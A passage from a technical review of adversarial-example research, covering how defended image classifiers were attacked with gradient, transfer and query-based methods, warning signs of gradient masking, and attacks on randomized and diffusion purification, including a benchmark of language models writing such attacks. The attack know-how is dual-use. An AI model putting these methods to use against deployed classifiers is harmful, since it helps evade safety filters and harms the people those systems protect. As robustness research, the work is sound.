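| HGD | 100 | 95.5 | not listed | not listed |

NATTACK nearly matched the white-box attacks without access to any weights. Its apparent win on pixel deflection may not mean much, because the 97% it beat matches the targeted success rate that Athalye and Carlini reported, while NATTACK needed only to cause some wrong label. The result for Guo and colleagues' transformations is also hard to compare, because it is a single figure for the whole group and the attack budget is uncertain. Li and colleagues state a Euclidean budget of 0.05. Athalye and colleagues gave the same value in their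 text, where they must have meant 0.005. If Li and colleagues actually used 0.05, they allowed ten times as much change.

The query-limited attack closely resembles SPSA but uses Gaussian directions instead of directions with ±1 entries. It fooled the undefended network every time but succeeded only 8.5% of the time against pixel deflection, so anyone who relied on it would have judged that defense robust. Randomness is a likely cause. Two runs of pixel deflection on the same image give different scores, and the slope formula divides that random difference by a small number, which amplifies it.

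Li and colleagues attribute the query-limited attack's lower success to non-smooth networks, which make estimated gradients unreliable, and say that their own method, NATTACK, doesn't depend on such estimates. This overstates the difference, since NATTACK also moves the center of its sampling distribution by an average of random shifts weighted by the loss. On a CIFAR10 defense, they gave the query-limited attack NATTACK's treatment of the projection, change of variables and normalized losses. Its success rose from 42.3% to 90.9%, compared with 91.2% for NATTACK, so most of the gap came from how the attacks used their estimates.

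A gradient-free attack can fail even on an undefended model if it uses too few evaluations. In an appendix, Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA for up to 300 steps on an ordinary ResNet-50 with ε = 2. The model's accuracy was 29% with a batch size of 256, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. ZOO, run without the shortcuts its inventors used for large images, still left accuracy at 10% with the largest batch size.

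### Three ways of attacking the same system

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Work per step | How it can miss adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with exact gradients | Weights, cleaning code and a usable derivative throughout | One forward and one backward pass | The gradient is missing or misleading |
| BPDA | Weights, cleaning code and a good stand-in | The same, for each random draw | The stand-in is poor |
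| SPSA | The defended system's class scores | Thousands of forward passes | Too few evaluations, or a badly chosen δ |

Li and colleagues found that their white-box attack took about 4 seconds per ImageNet image, while NATTACK took about 71. Adding a second network, trained to guess a good starting point, cut NATTACK's time to 48 seconds. There is little reason to start with any attack other than PGD against a differentiable defense like HGD.

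An image that fools the real system doesn't need a second attack to confirm it, because anyone can clean it, classify it and check the label. Agreement between attacks adds something else. BPDA's 0% on JPEG left open the possibility that only an attacker with the weights and a well-chosen stand-in could find such images. SPSA found them from class scores alone, so the weakness can't be a peculiarity of the stand-in. The two results also came from separate teams working at about the same time, which makes a shared coding error less likely. (NATTACK's results are less independent in this respect, since Li and colleagues took all four defended ImageNet models from the earlier attack papers.)

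Agreement between the attacks is most useful when they all fail. Each of the three can miss adversarial images for a different reason, so a defense that only hides its gradient should do much worse against at least one of them. Uesato and colleagues compared PGD, a gradient attack, with SPSA on an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network at ε = 8, which they had not expected to hide its gradient. The network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA fooled it on only 0.2% of the images where PGD had failed. Li and colleagues report similarly close success rates on a network of the same kind, 46.9% for the white-box attack and 47.9% for NATTACK.

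## Telling shattered gradients from robustness

When PGD fails against a defended classifier, comparing it with other attacks on the same system can help a tester find out whether a bad gradient caused the failure. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest it did. Shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong, can produce these results, but so can other kinds of gradient masking.

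### Five warning signs

The reasoning is much the same for all five. An attacker who can do everything another can, and more, should cause at least as many errors. If the more capable attacker causes fewer, its attack has failed to find some adversarial images.

An iterative attack such as PGD should do at least as well as a single-step attack such as FGSM, because it can take the same step and then improve on it. If FGSM causes more misclassifications, PGD has probably become stuck at a local optimum. This inference holds only when the attacks are computed on the defended system itself. FGSM also beat its iterative version in the first tests of SHIELD, pixel deflection and total-variation minimization, but those attacks were computed without the cleaning step.

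White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, because an attacker who has the weights can also run any black-box attack. If adversarial images transferred from another network fool the defended model more often than a gradient attack on the model itself, its gradients are probably not much use for finding adversarial images.

An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, since the attacker can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that even a limit, ε, of half the pixel range lets an attacker turn any image solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defense, built from generative models, that its designers had attacked with an ε that large on handwritten digits. Those attacks still failed to reduce accuracy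 to 0%.

If a tester tries 100,000 or more random changes within the perturbation bound and finds an adversarial image where the gradient attack found none, the gradient attack needs to be improved. The effects of random pixel changes mostly cancel out in a large image, so random sampling finds adversarial images only if they are fairly common, and a working gradient attack would find them much sooner.

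The generative defense showed this sign too. A few thousand random trials brought its accuracy on digits below 50%, partly because the defense draws random values at test time. Tramèr and colleagues found that it misclassified even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could keep submitting the same image until it was misclassified. At a 5% error rate, fourteen submissions give about an even chance of at least one mistake.

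Finally, a larger bound should help the attacker, because every change allowed at ε = 4 is also allowed at ε = 16. If the success rate stays level as the bound grows, the attack isn't using the larger changes that the bound allows.

Rounding shows why a tester needs more than one of these checks. FGSM and PGD both fail on a step function, so FGSM has no real advantage over PGD and the first sign doesn't appear. But PGD gains little from a larger ε beyond extra noise, and transferred images can do far more damage than PGD does. Either result would reveal the shattered gradients.

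### A sign in a defense's own results

The published results for thermometer encoding contained a sign of shattered gradients that its designers didn't recognize. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on the encoding's rows of zeros and ones, so they built a white-box attack that works on them and trained the network on images from it. On CIFAR10 at ε = 8, the network kept 80% accuracy against that attack, but only 67% against images transferred from a standard adversarially trained network.

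For at least 13 of every 100 test images, the transferred version had therefore fooled the network even though the white-box attack had failed. A reader could have calculated this from the paper's two numbers without running any experiments.

The problem was much larger than the gap suggested. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the same kind of network with BPDA, accuracy fell to 30%, 50 points below the original claim. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy in the same comparison, so the encoding had made the network less robust. They explain this result by suggesting that the network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

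### Attacks that nobody ran

Comparing white-box with black-box attacks, or checking for the other warning signs, can expose a failed white-box attack only if someone ran one. The original tests of SHIELD, pixel deflection, HGD and the transformations of Guo and colleagues did not include a white-box attack.

HGD's original results look normal by the checklist's standards. At ε = 16, the attacks that Liao and colleagues called "white-box" lowered the logit-guided version's accuracy more than the black-box attacks did, and the iterative attack lowered it more than FGSM. Accuracy was also lower at ε = 16 than at ε = 4. All three comparisons came out as expected because the attacks were on networks without the denoiser, and those networks' gradients worked normally. The results therefore give no information about the gradient of the whole system.

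The missing attack, PGD on the whole system, would not have shown signs of shattered gradients either. It reduced HGD's accuracy to 0%, as it should when the gradient is sound.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* proposes a more useful test for cases like this, which is to ask, before running any experiment, whether the evaluation would find adversarial images if they existed. For a transferred attack, the question is whether even a perfect attack on the substitute would fool the defended system. There was no reason to expect that with HGD, because the substitute lacked the denoiser and nothing in the attack was designed to get through it. A tester could have seen this problem from the description of the experiment.

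### A defense that passes the checklist

Athalye and colleagues had warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking. Other researchers began to use the list as a test, concluding that a defense with none of the signs must be robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that do this and offer a counterexample on ImageNet.

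Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random Gaussian noise inside the network, for instance to its weights. Training sets the strength of the noise along with everything else, and the network also goes through adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with and without the noise. They attacked it with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, then repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step. These are the accuracies, in percent, for noise in the weights with one strength per layer:

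| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested at ε = 2, no noise | 82.90 | 65.44 | not needed |
| Trained and tested at ε = 2, with noise | 83.16 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
| Trained and tested at ε = 4, no noise | 78.12 | 50.94 | not needed |
| Trained and tested at ε = 4, with noise | 82.02 | 60.60 | 44.50 |

At ε = 4, the noise seemed to add almost ten points of robustness, but under EOT it lowered robustness by more than six. Popovic and colleagues also varied where they added the noise and how many values shared one noise strength, and they repeated the experiment on a transformer with all 1,000 classes. In all sixteen comparisons, the noisy network was more robust than the plain one under ordinary PGD and less robust under PGD with EOT.

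The experiment clearly shows that the noise was masking the gradient. The evidence that the defense passes the checklist is weaker, because Popovic and colleagues rely on the paper that introduced the defense and don't run all five checks on their own ImageNet networks. Their results do rule out the first sign in the version shown above, since PGD did more damage than FGSM at both values of ε.

The masking could easily go unnoticed because ordinary PGD still does a lot of damage when noise makes each gradient less accurate. At ε = 2, it came within eight points of the stronger attack. The checklist is meant to catch cases where a weaker attack beats a stronger one, such as FGSM beating PGD, but a white-box attack can lose several points of effectiveness and still beat FGSM, transferred images and random search. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but they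 warn that even this may not catch every case.

A paper can also lack warning signs because it reports too few results. Tramèr and colleagues found this with a defense that adds noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores shift too much. Its designers claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR10 at ε = 8 but reported little beyond detection rates.

This detector caught standard attacks because Carlini–Wagner images lie so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their predicted class, while PGD images have abnormally confident scores. Tramèr and colleagues instead optimized each attacked image to match the class scores of an ordinary image from another class, averaging over the noise. The classifier got every attacked image wrong, and the detector caught none of them. The detector's designers had already tried PGD with EOT, the attack that exposed Parametric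 Noise Injection, but it failed here because it maximized the wrong quantity.

### Which attacker matters

Some of the defenses' designers would object that all this assumes an unlikely attacker, since an outsider who wants to get an image past a company's filter usually doesn't have the company's neural network. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defense's purpose affects how to test it. They say that protecting a particular spam detector from people who can't access the model calls for a very different evaluation from measuring the worst-case behavior of a self-driving car's vision system.

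Uesato and colleagues, who broke HGD, describe much of the reported progress against white-box attacks as "illusory", but they credit HGD and ensemble adversarial training with real progress against black-box attacks. They were referring to the NIPS 2017 competition, which HGD won against attackers who had no access to the model and didn't know which defense they faced.

One can also argue for keeping part of a defense secret, as Athalye and colleagues acknowledged for quilting. The obvious part to hide is the patch collection. Cryptography similarly combines a public method with a secret key.

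Carlini and colleagues say that the defender must be able to replace a secret of this kind easily if it leaks, and that an attacker who can query the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Quilting might meet the first condition, since the defender can cut new patches from other photographs, though a classifier trained on quilted images might then need retraining. It is unknown whether quilting meets the second. An attacker might not need the actual patches, because patches cut from similar photographs could be close enough to build a working substitute. Nobody seems to have tested this on ImageNet.

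The critics reject testing a defense against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Athalye and Carlini write that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", because any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place and look for a way around it. In their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks also tend to fail against black-box ones. The 2019 guidelines say there is "no justification" for studying an unaware attacker. According to the guidelines, Carlini and Wagner regret not stating explicitly in their 2017 paper that they meant this attacker only as a minimum test, and they ask people to stop citing the paper to justify using it.

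Athalye and colleagues think a threat model should at least let the attacker query the system and know the network's design and training method. They also object to limits on the attacker's computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand attack steps. In their view, a defense is no more robust if it only increases the time needed to find each adversarial image from one second to ten.

The critics' second argument doesn't involve a real attacker. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attack that searches for failures might find it quickly. On this view, the attack is a way to test the system, and it makes no sense to weaken the test by hiding part of the system.

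Much of the disagreement comes from conflating attackers who lack the model's weights with attackers who also don't know about the cleaning step. It is reasonable to assume that an attacker lacks the weights, but that doesn't imply the attacker is unaware of the cleaning. Against SHIELD, an attacker without any of the weights gained almost 17 points just by knowing about the compression.

Access to the system's outputs matters even more. NATTACK broke HGD without using its weights, so HGD gives little protection if an attacker can query it many times. The case for HGD is strongest when the attacker has no weights, cannot query the system and must commit to an image in advance. The competition tested that situation, and HGD did well on average, though not against every attack. The critics are right that these results support a much narrower claim than the word "white-box" in the original paper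 suggests.

### How testing changed

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defenses published in 2017 were tested against adaptive attacks in their original papers. About a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020.

As part of that change, Carlini and colleagues turned the warning signs into routine checks in their 2019 guidelines and added others. They advised testers to attack the complete defense, use EOT for random steps, consider BPDA for steps without a derivative, and try at least one attack that uses no gradients. They also advised doubling the number of attack steps to see whether the success rate rises, which would mean the attack had not converged.

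Two of the recommendations would have been especially useful for testing random cleaning steps. One is to fix the random values, for example by using a single dropout mask in total-variation minimization, and attack that version first. If the attack still fails, randomness isn't the cause, and the attack probably has a fault. The other is to try any new attack on a defense already known to be broken, because it is easy to invent an attack that never works.

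The guidelines also recommend reporting results for each image. If one attack fools half of the test images and a second fools the other half, accuracy is 50% under each attack, but an attacker who can try both fools every image. Published tables usually give a separate score for each attack, which hides this. Per-image results also make comparisons between gradient and gradient-free attacks more informative, because a gradient attack can do better on average and still miss many images that a gradient-free attack fools.

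Carlini and colleagues call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation and tell readers not to follow it blindly. Some useless defenses would probably satisfy every item, while some of the strongest known defenses, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, don't.

A year later, Tramèr and colleagues tested how much the new habits had helped. They chose thirteen defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of which had been tested against adaptive attacks by their own designers. Their attacks reduced every defense's accuracy to substantially below the original claim. They contacted the designers of all thirteen. One team never replied, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

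Breaking the defenses required no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defenses with attacks that broke earlier ones, without adapting the attacks. Others had made their attacks too complicated, for example by trying to defeat every component at once when only one or two mattered.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, destroys the gradient on purpose. Each layer passes on only its largest responses, so a tiny change to the image can switch which responses get through and make the class scores jump. Its designers assumed that gradient attacks are always stronger than black-box ones, and the black-box attacks they tried used only transferred images. Tramèr and colleagues say that such attacks rarely succeed more than half the time and so can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy.

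Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step to smooth out the jumps. On CIFAR10 at ε = 8, the plain version's accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained version's fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, masking gradients had weakened the adversarial training that the defense was meant to strengthen.

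### Automated attacks

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. That rules out a fixed recipe, but not a language model that reads each defense's code and writes an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models do this.

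They collected 51 defense implementations from research code, covering 46 papers, and added 24 simplified versions written as exercises for students. Their system gave a language model each defense's code and 1,000 images, and let it write, run and revise programs. The model had to complete four stages: run the defense correctly, make it differentiable, take one FGSM step, and extend that step into an iterative attack. An attack counted as a success if it cut accuracy to less than half its original level.

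Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises (75%), but the paper's headline figure for real defenses is only 13%. The paper reports that it broke 6 of the 51 real defenses in one place and 9 in another. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises (54%) and 11 real defenses (21%). Many of the exercises use the same ideas as published defenses, so much of the gap between exercises and real defenses probably comes from untidy research code. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

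Of the 51 real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 running and made 22 of those differentiable. Almost all the failures to make a defense differentiable came from a component with no obvious differentiable version, the obstacle BPDA was invented to get around. In one case the model replaced the missing gradient using a stand-in that returned the sum of the input pixels. The gradient of that sum is the same for every pixel, so an attacker can't use it to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken.

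An FGSM step was then useful against thirteen of the defenses, and the full attack succeeded against eleven. When a defense obfuscated its gradients, the model never found the right fix, and giving it a published attack on the same defense didn't help much.

These results are from March 2025 and will have dated quickly. *AutoAdvExBench* notes that language-model agents' scores on a software engineering benchmark had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. The attacks already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model. Anyone can check a successful automated attack by running the altered images through the defended classifier. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness, because in early 2025 the agent failed on most defenses, including many that people had already broken.

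## Later randomized and diffusion-based purification under the same tests

After 2018, designers tried to build cleaning steps that the new attacks could not defeat. Some combined about two dozen random transformations, so that an attacker would have too many outcomes to average over. Others used diffusion models, the networks used in many image generators, to redraw each photograph. Stronger attacks later reduced the accuracy of several of these defenses to 0% or close to it. Diffusion purification has kept some of its accuracy against small pixel changes, but on small images it has kept much less than its designers reported.

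### A barrage of weak defenses

*Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff, Sylvester and colleagues, 2019) introduced BaRT, a defense that combines transformations that are each weak alone. For each image, BaRT draws several transformations from a pool of 25 and applies them in random order with random settings. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and color changes among the transformations.

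Unlike the designers of the 2017 defenses, Raff and colleagues tested against an attacker who knew the defense and combined BPDA with EOT. They claim up to 24 times the accuracy of earlier work, and some protection even at ε = 32. A summary on NVIDIA's developer site, marked as AI-generated, puts top-5 accuracy under attack at 57.1%. Dividing by 24 gives about 2.4% for the earlier work, so the ratio is high largely because the baseline is very low.

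Sitawarin and colleagues found that the BPDA attack used to test BaRT was weak. They had to rebuild BaRT because its designers could not release the code or the trained weights. In their comparison on ten ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 52% to 25% when the attack used exact gradients where possible instead of trained approximations of BaRT's transforms. A longer attack might have lowered accuracy further.

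They then tried to build the strongest random defense they could using only differentiable transformations. An automated search chose how often and how strongly to apply each one, scoring every candidate by its accuracy under attack. Their improved attack reduced this tuned defense's accuracy from 89.0% to 6.3%. With momentum but without the new loss, the attack left accuracy at 23%. With the new loss and the extra weight on shortcut connections but without momentum, it left accuracy at 51%.

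AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, left the same defense at 85.5% accuracy, even with ten random draws per gradient. One reason is that its attacks usually stop at the first misclassification, but a random defense may well classify the same image correctly on the next draw.

Adversarial training did better on the same ten classes: a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 37.1% accuracy under attack, though it scored about 11 points lower on ordinary images. Adding adversarial training to the random defense raised its accuracy under attack only from 6.3% to 8.7%. The improved attack needed more than a thousand steps to level off, but Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 steps in training. The random defense did better on CIFAR10 at ε = 8, where a tuned version kept 29.9%, but the adversarially trained network kept 45.3%.

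### Attacks that skip the averaging

EOT had broken the randomized defenses of 2017, and researchers came to assume that attackers needed it against such defenses. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption by rerunning the published attacks without EOT. They used a single random draw per step and adjusted the number and size of the steps.

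The original attack on the transformations of Guo and colleagues used 1,000 steps with 30 draws per step. It still succeeded on 99.0% of images with one draw per step and smaller steps. An attack with 200 steps and one draw per step succeeded every time against random resizing and padding, where the original attack had used 30,000 gradient computations.

This works because PGD makes a fresh random draw at every step. If the steps are small, their random parts largely cancel over the attack, much as they would if the attacker had averaged several draws before each step. The randomness that Guo and colleagues had considered important therefore did not even add much computation to the attack.

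Averaging does help when a defense is random enough. Gao and colleagues tested randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to the image and takes a majority vote over many copies. With heavy noise on ImageNet, 1,000 single-draw steps produced the chosen label on 34.8% of images. Using the same number of gradients as 100 steps with ten draws each raised this to 40.3%. (Randomized smoothing has another use that these attacks don't affect, which is to certify how large a change a classifier can tolerate.)

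### How retraining removes the protection

A very random cleaning step makes an ordinary classifier inaccurate, so the defender usually retrains the classifier on cleaned images. Gao and colleagues argue that this undoes the defense, because retraining teaches the classifier to give the same answer whatever the random draw. If the cleaning has no effect on its answers, the classifier behaves as if there were no cleaning.

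They prove a version of this for a simple problem. Each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centered at +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which makes the input noisier and raises it by 1 on average.

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correct answers that survive the attack. If the attacker can move the input by ε, this is

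Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1)

for the undefended classifier, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the defense added but no retraining, it becomes

[ Ψ(−ε) + Ψ(2 − ε) ] / [ Ψ(0) + Ψ(2) ]

where Ψ is the same distribution widened to a variance of 1 + σ². Retraining moves the decision threshold to the new center, which gives Ψ(1 − ε) / Ψ(1). A majority vote over many draws then removes the blur, and the formula returns to the undefended one. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the formulas give these percentages:

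| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |
| Random number added | 71.1 | 60.9 | 85.7 |
| Retrained | 76.0 | 63.8 | 83.9 |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1 | 69.1 | 82.2 |

The defense never increases the number of correct answers under attack. It does improve the measure in the last column, until retraining and voting remove the benefit. This is because the defense makes the classifier wrong more often before any attack, and the answers that are still right tend to be furthest from the threshold. Gao and colleagues likewise attribute the apparent robustness of such defenses to the errors the defenses introduce.

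Experiments on real networks, which are far more complicated, gave the same result. Gao and colleagues applied up to six BaRT transformations to the ten-class ImageNet subset at ε = 8. After they retrained the classifier on transformed images, its accuracy on ordinary images rose above 90%, and the attacks succeeded nearly every time. They did not retrain for all 25 transformations because of the computation required, so the result for all 25 is an extrapolation.

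Retraining helped Guo and colleagues' defenses largely because the attacker in their tests computed the adversarial images on a different network. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that randomized purification hinders an attacker who knows little about the transformations and can send only a few queries.

### Cleaning an image by adding noise

Diffusion models offered a cleaning step that could alter an image heavily and still return a sharp photograph. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known example. It uses an existing diffusion model and classifier, neither of which needs training on attacked images.

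A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures at many noise levels, and can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise. DiffPure starts partway along, from a noisy version of the incoming image x:

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

Here n is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α falls from 1 toward 0 as the chosen time t* rises from 0 to 1. The model then removes the noise in many small steps and passes the result to the classifier. In DiffPure's default version, each removal step adds a little new noise, so the same image comes out slightly different every time.

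Nie and colleagues prove that adding more noise never increases the distance between the distributions of attacked and clean images. Enough noise therefore makes the two hard to tell apart. But it also destroys the picture's content, so t* has to be a compromise, and they chose 0.15 for ImageNet.

Most of the perturbation survives at that setting. With the usual noise schedule, α is about 0.79, so each pixel change keeps about 89% of its size under noise with a standard deviation of roughly 59 gray levels. That noise hides a 4-level change in any single pixel, but if a classifier added up all 150,528 values with weights of equal size, a 4-level perturbation aligned with those weights would still change the total more than 20 times as much as the noise typically would. DiffPure's protection therefore depends on the denoising network not rebuilding the harmful pattern, and an attacker can try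 to make the network rebuild it.

At ε = 4, with ResNet-50 as the classifier, DiffPure scored 40.93% on ImageNet under AutoAttack with 20 draws per gradient. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison scored 37.89%. With two other classifiers, DiffPure scored 44.39% and 43.18%. The tests used 512 images because they take a lot of compute, so the three-point lead with ResNet-50 amounts to about 16 images.

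### Why the exact gradient is expensive

Every operation in DiffPure is differentiable, so an attacker could in principle compute its gradients with the chain rule, as with the denoiser of Liao and colleagues. The obstacle is memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate values from every layer and DiffPure runs its whole denoising network once per step. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that tracking gradients through five steps of a 2 GB model for 256-by-256 images takes up to 25 GB. At that rate, 150 steps would take about 750 GB.

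To save memory, testers have shortened the chain. In *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, the ImageNet attacks could run the denoising network at most ten times per attack step. According to *DiffAttack* (2023), standard attacks also fail because of randomness and because gradients vanish or explode over the long chain.

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which starts from the cleaned image and solves a second equation that runs the denoising in reverse, computing the gradient along the way. Memory use stays constant however many steps there are, because the method reconstructs the intermediate images instead of storing them. But the numerical solver makes errors, so the reconstructed images can differ from those the denoising produced, and the gradient is then computed from slightly wrong images. Nie and colleagues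 note that the gradient is close to exact only if these errors are small.

*Test-time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (2024) similarly criticizes the original test for calling the adjoint method only once for the entire chain. According to the paper, calling it several times along the chain gives AutoAttack enough information to find more damaging changes.

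Gradient checkpointing is a slower alternative that gives the exact gradient. It stores only some results from the forward pass and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. *ADBM* (2024) combines it with PGD, using many steps and many random draws, and describes the extra computation as worthwhile "to avoid a false sense of security".

BPDA with the identity takes much less compute, but it suits diffusion models poorly because the identity approximates changes in their output less accurately than changes in JPEG's. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how different purification steps respond to ordinary images. JPEG and simple blurring stayed close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers made larger, structured changes even when there was no adversarial perturbation to remove.

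### DiffPure with better gradients

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with direct backpropagation through a shorter denoising chain, which removes the same total amount of noise in a few large steps instead of many small ones. The attacker then tests the resulting images on the actual defense. The gradient is still approximate, but it comes from the same denoising network performing nearly the same purification.

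They tested DiffPure on CIFAR10 at ε = 8, using PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step. Nie and colleagues had tested it with the same kind of classifier at the same ε, under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. The accuracies, in percent, are:

| Source of the gradient | AutoAttack | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.6 | 74.4 |
| Shortened chain | 63.6 | 46.8 |

Neither the switch to PGD nor the shortened chain accounts for the drop alone. PGD did no better than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, but when both used the shortened chain, PGD left accuracy 17 points lower. BPDA was weaker than all four combinations of attack and gradient method, leaving accuracy at 81.5%. When *ADBM* computed full gradients instead, DiffPure kept 45.8% accuracy, in a test where its accuracy on ordinary images was about the same as in Lee and Kim's, so the shortened chain probably did little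 to weaken the attack.

Some other defenses lost far more. DISCO, a purifier that rebuilds colors with a learned function and doesn't use diffusion, kept 47.2% under BPDA and 0.0% under an attack with exact gradients. A third method, GDMP, also uses a diffusion model but steers each denoising step back toward the incoming image, to keep the content intact. Lee and Kim tried it with two ways of measuring closeness to that image, and without any steering:

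| Steering | No attack | BPDA | PGD with the shortened chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| By pixel differences | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| By structural similarity | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

Steering toward an attacked image presumably restores some of the attack. Under BPDA, the three versions look robust to within two points of each other. Anyone choosing between them on those scores would have picked the last because it is the most accurate on ordinary images, even though it has almost no robustness.

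Nie and colleagues had reported that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier made the classifier more robust. With better gradients, Lee and Kim found the opposite for one such classifier. Its accuracy under attack was 69.0% by itself, 58.2% behind a diffusion purifier, and 53.0% when the purifier used more noise.

### Is it the noise or the cleaning?

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that these models resist attack mostly because they are random, not because they remove perturbations. It tests them against an attacker who, unlike the white-box attackers described so far, also knows the random draws. It concludes that the models do little to purify an attacked image when the attacker knows the draws.

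Nie and colleagues' results seemed to show that random denoising steps made the defense stronger. When they replaced those steps with deterministic ones, accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. But that comparison depends on the adjoint gradients used in the attack. Lee and Kim made a similar comparison and measured 44.8% accuracy with random steps and 37.2% with deterministic steps, a gap of under 8 points instead of 31. Much of the advantage Nie and colleagues measured probably came from attacking with poor gradients. The deterministic versions also still added random noise at the start, so neither comparison shows the effect of removing all randomness.

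Averaging gradients over more random purifications doesn't always make an attack stronger. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *DiffHammer* that useful gradients can cancel out. If half of the possible purifications would fail when a pixel gets brighter and the other half when it gets darker, the average gradient for that pixel is near zero. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool.

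They also object to testing each attacked image only once, as do Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) in *DiffBreak*. Because purification is random, an attacker who can resubmit an image needs it to fail only once. *DiffBreak* attributes the rest of the overestimate of robustness to inaccurate gradients, and reports that diffusion purification "collapses" when a test allows resubmission.

This criticism is fair where the attacker can keep trying, but resubmission changes what the test measures because it can raise a random defense's error rate even on ordinary images, as with the generative defense that Tramèr and colleagues examined. The tester can separate the two effects only by resubmitting ordinary images the same number of times. A defender could also average several purifications before answering. With heavy noise, Lee and Kim found that averaging 40 runs raised accuracy on ordinary images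 by about 8 points and left accuracy under attack roughly unchanged.

### Results from 2026

Kassis and colleagues also devised an attack that makes broad, smooth (low-frequency) changes to an image. It limits these changes with a measure of how different two images look to people, rather than keeping each pixel change within a small bound. *TARO* (2026) ran this attack on CIFAR10 with 20 draws per gradient. Accuracy was 0.0% for both a version of DiffPure and a purifier that removes the noise in one step.

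Broad changes are a natural choice for attacking a diffusion model. The added noise obscures fine detail first, so the model generates new detail but keeps the coarse shapes and shading of the incoming image. A perturbation made of coarse shading can therefore survive purification. This zero is consistent with the 46.8% because the two attacks were allowed different kinds of changes. *TARO* also proposes its own purifier and reports that it holds up much better, but other researchers need to test that claim with their own attacks.

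*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies diffusion purifiers to web pages that AI agents read as images. Its attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step, with checkpointing, and uses BPDA only for JPEG. It also reports checks of the kind Carlini and colleagues recommended. Running the attack for longer lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the original attack on the second had stopped too early. Testing the finished attack images on 32 new random draws changed the main scores by less than 3 points.

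To check for masked gradients, the paper raised the perturbation bound to 128 levels out of 255. Accuracy fell to 30% and 35%, but at that bound any accuracy above chance means the attack missed something. The check covered only ten pages, too few to determine how much the attack missed.

### ImageNet at ε = 4

Lee and Kim also compared DiffPure with adversarially trained networks on ImageNet. Their results for ResNet-50 are shown below alongside the original ones, in percent. The adversarially trained network is from Salman et al. (2020) and is the strongest adversarially trained ResNet-50 in both comparisons.

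| Defense | No attack | Under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 67.8 | 40.9 | AutoAttack, 20 draws |
| Adversarial training | 64.0 | 37.9 | AutoAttack |
| DiffPure | 71.5 | 38.7 | PGD, 20 steps, 20 draws |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 70.7 | 42.2 | PGD, 20 steps, 20 draws |
| Adversarial training | 63.9 | 39.1 | PGD, 20 steps |

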